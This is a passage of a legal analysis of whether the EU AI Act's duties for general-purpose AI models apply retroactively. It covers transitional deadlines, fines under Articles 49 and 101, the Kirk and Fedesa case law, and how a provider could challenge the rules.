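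However, counting the two-week notification period from 2022 for a model that crossed the threshold then would be retroactive in the forbidden sense. Nothing in the Act clearly requires this reading, so a court should reject it. This is another reason to treat 2 August 2027 as the deadline for notifying existing models.

The distinction between finished and continuing situations also helps providers that withdrew a model completely before 2 August 2025. The wording of Article 111(3) could cover such a model, but the provider's involvement ended before any of the duties applied. A recital in the Landfill Directive excludes sites from its closure rules if they closed before member states had to apply the directive. The AI Act has no equivalent for models, but a court would probably want clearer wording before it required a training summary for a model that nobody had supplied since 2024.

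The argument is weaker if the provider withdrew the model in 2026, because Chapter V already applied by then and the provider knew a deadline was coming.

### Is it retroactive to require documents about past training?

The provider has to write the documents by August 2027, even though they describe earlier events. A duty to disclose what happened in 2023 is not retroactive, because it does not change whether those events were lawful at the time.

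The rule would become retroactive if the Commission treated a lack of old records as a breach in itself. For example, if a company did not measure the energy it used to train a model in 2023, the Commission cannot penalise it for that, because the Act did not yet require the measurement. The Commission can still require an estimate now.

A company that deletes its training logs in 2026 is in a worse position, because the Act has been public for two years by then and the company can see that it will need the logs. It could truthfully say in 2027 that the information no longer exists, but it would struggle to show that it had made its "best efforts" to supply it.

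### Is it retroactive to require a copyright policy for data already collected?

As long as a copyright policy adopted in 2027 governs only later data collection, the duty to adopt one is not retroactive.

The Commission could go further and argue that a policy is inadequate unless the provider removes works that it collected in 2022 against the rightsholders' wishes. That would attach a new consequence to a finished act, and the Court's usual approach would exclude it because Article 53 does not clearly require it. The Commission could cite the landfill judgment, in which AMA had to pay more for waste it had already delivered. But that waste still had to be looked after, and the directive expressly required the disposal price to cover that cost. Article 53 has no similar provision on removing data.

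### Can the Commission fine a provider for earlier conduct?

EU law is much stricter about retroactive penalties. In January 1983, a British court fined Kent Kirk, the captain of a Danish vessel, for fishing within 12 miles of the British coast, as the German case note *Der Fall Regina ./. Kirk* describes. Later that month, the Council authorised member states to restrict fishing in such waters, with effect from 1 January, before Kirk's voyage. The Court of Justice held that this backdated authorisation could not justify the penalty.

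The Court showed how the rules differ in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), known as Fedesa. It had annulled a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming because of a procedural mistake. Two weeks later, the Council readopted the ban with a deadline that had already passed. The Court accepted the backdating in general, because it avoided a gap in the law and traders could not have expected the Council to change its mind. But it held that the backdated ban could not support criminal proceedings.

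Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the same protection. Nobody may be convicted for an act that was not an offence at the time, or receive a heavier penalty than the one then applicable. Article 49 probably covers the AI Act's fines, although the Commission could argue that it does not because they are administrative. The Court has applied the ban on retroactive penalties to competition fines, which are also based on turnover. The AI Act's fines, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover, are clearly meant to punish and deter.

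Most of the Act's chapter on penalties applied from 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, did not apply until 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, shows this exception in Article 113. The table shows what the delay means for a missing training summary.

| Situation | Did the duty apply? | Can the Commission fine the provider? |
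|---|---|---|
| New model released in October 2025; summary published in June 2026 | Yes, from release | Probably not, because Article 101 did not yet apply |
| The same model, still without a summary in December 2026 | Yes | Yes, for the period since 2 August 2026 |
| Existing model without a summary in June 2027 | Not yet | No |
| The same model, still without a summary in October 2027 | Yes, since 2 August 2027 | Yes, for the period since 2 August 2027 |

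The Commission's best argument for fining the provider in the first row is that the provider knew the summary was compulsory and that fines were coming, because the Act had been public since July 2024. Kirk's case was different, because the Council adopted its authorisation only after his voyage. But Article 49 refers to the penalty "applicable at the time", and no penalty applied to these providers before August 2026. Article 101 makes the duration of a breach relevant to the amount of the fine, so the lack of a penalty before that date should also reduce the fine in the second row.

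For existing models, the Commission might try to rely on the duty to "take the necessary steps" before August 2027. But if a provider did nothing until June 2027 and still met the deadline, it would be hard to say which step it had failed to take, or when, and a penalty needs a clearer basis. If the provider missed the deadline, the Commission could fine it for being late, starting from August 2027.

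Article 49 also entitles an offender to a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. This rule already existed in a number of member states, according to the official explanation reproduced on the website Judging the Charter. Suppose a provider failed to assess the risks of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission then raised the threshold to 10^26. The provider might argue that it should no longer be fined. The Commission could answer that it had updated a technical measure and still regarded the earlier failure as a breach. The Commission's argument seems stronger, unless it raised the threshold because it had concluded that such models should never have been covered.

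### The best case a provider could bring

A provider with an unchanged model from 2023 could argue as follows:

1. Chapter V applies to a provider because it places a model on the market, and the Commission accepts that this happens only once for each model.
2. The provider did this in 2023, so its situation was finished before the Act existed.
3. It was entitled to expect that the release would not lead to new duties years later.
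4. Some of the duties are impossible or unreasonably expensive to meet for a model that it has already trained.
5. The legislator exempted older high-risk systems whose design stays the same, so it could have exempted unchanged models too.

The provider would conclude that Chapter V cannot lawfully apply to its model.

The point about first release is stronger than it looks. Providers of existing models rely on the same definition to keep their later deadline when they sign up new customers, and the Commission cannot easily abandon that definition. But after the first release, the provider still supplies the model, earns money from it and, if it offers the model through an API, runs it on its own servers. The duties to keep documents up to date, report incidents and protect the model from theft all concern this continuing activity, so the provider is more like an employer whose contract is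 still running than an importer whose wine has cleared customs.

Open-weight models are a harder case, because a provider that published the parameters in 2023 may have done little since. If it still offers the download, it is still supplying the model. If it removed the files before August 2025 and only other people's copies remain, it has a much stronger argument that it had already stopped supplying the model.

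The provider could still lose even if a court considered the situation finished. The Court applies new rules to finished situations if the wording clearly requires it, and Article 111(3) expressly covers models released before August 2025. The Act would then have to pass the stricter test from Racke, which depends on the Act's purpose and the provider's legitimate expectations.

The provider's claim about its expectations is weak. The Court protects expectations that an EU institution has created, for instance through a specific assurance, and no institution promised developers that it would leave general-purpose models unregulated. In Fedesa, an earlier directive had stated that the effects of the hormones still needed detailed study and had required the Commission to take account of scientific developments. The Court held that traders could not, even so, expect the Council to base its decision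 on science alone. AI developers had even less to rely on in 2023, when the Act was already under negotiation.

The legislature may still have to protect businesses from sudden harm. In *Case C-315/96* (Lopex), the Court said that a change to customs rules may require measures to protect traders from "unforeseeable and irreparable damage". The long notice largely addresses this concern, because providers have had since July 2024 to prepare. If compliance costs more than an old model earns, the provider can withdraw it, which may be expensive but was foreseeable.

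The provider has a better argument that some duties are impossible to meet, but it does not support a complete exemption. Under the test in Fedesa, a measure must be suitable and necessary, must be the least burdensome of the suitable options, and must not cause disadvantages out of proportion to its aim. Where the legislator has wide discretion, the Court intervenes only if the measure is "manifestly inappropriate". It upheld the hormone ban even though some traders faced substantial losses. Testing a model and writing documents is a much smaller burden than losing a product.

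Missing training data is a difficulty for providers, and the Commission addresses it in documents that it can withdraw. If the Commission withdrew them, a provider would have a stronger case on the affected part of the training summary. Even then, a court could interpret the duty as requiring only what the provider can reasonably supply, without striking down the rule or the rest of Chapter V.

The legislator would find the difference in treatment between models and high-risk systems the hardest to justify. The provider could argue that exempting unchanged high-risk systems but not unchanged models breaches the principle of equal treatment, which requires the legislator to treat comparable cases alike unless it has an objective reason not to. The 2026 amendment made the difference starker, and there is no published explanation of why the legislator treated models more strictly.

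A court would probably find that a recruitment system and a general-purpose model are not comparable. A recruitment system has one purpose, while hundreds of companies may build products on the same model and need information that only its provider has. The most capable models can also pose risks on a much larger scale. The lack of an explanation for treating them differently is unlikely to invalidate the rule, because in Fedesa the Court accepted a preamble that stated the law's objectives clearly enough. The unequal-treatment argument would be stronger against requiring a training summary for an old model with few customers than against requiring safety testing for one that is still widely used.

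### How would a challenge reach the courts?

It is too late to challenge the Act directly, because a company normally has to bring an action for annulment within about two months of publication. A company can still challenge the rule indirectly. If the Commission fined the company or rejected its arguments about a model's classification, the company could ask the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul that decision because the rule behind it was unlawful. The EU courts can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act. A national court that doubted the rule's validity could also refer the question to the Court of Justice.

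Technius, an online platform company, used the indirect route against the Digital Services Act. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists the issues in the General Court's judgment of 14 October 2026, including legal certainty, equal treatment, the right to be heard, and the legality of the article under which the Commission had designated a very large platform. A provider contesting the classification of an old AI model would raise many of the same issues. The General Court also found that Technius still had an interest in a ruling, which could matter to a provider whose model leaves the systemic-risk class while its case is pending.

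Article 111(3) gives the provider until 2027 to comply, so persuading a court to strike out only that paragraph might leave the provider worse off. Law firms have mostly discussed the clause as a benefit. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, for example, describes it as "grandfathering" that could ease the problems of companies that modify models. Without a transitional provision, new rules apply immediately to the future effects of an earlier situation, as a judgment summarised by Lexploria, a legal database, confirms. The provider could therefore lose the extra time and still have the duties, unless it showed that the duties themselves cannot apply to its model.
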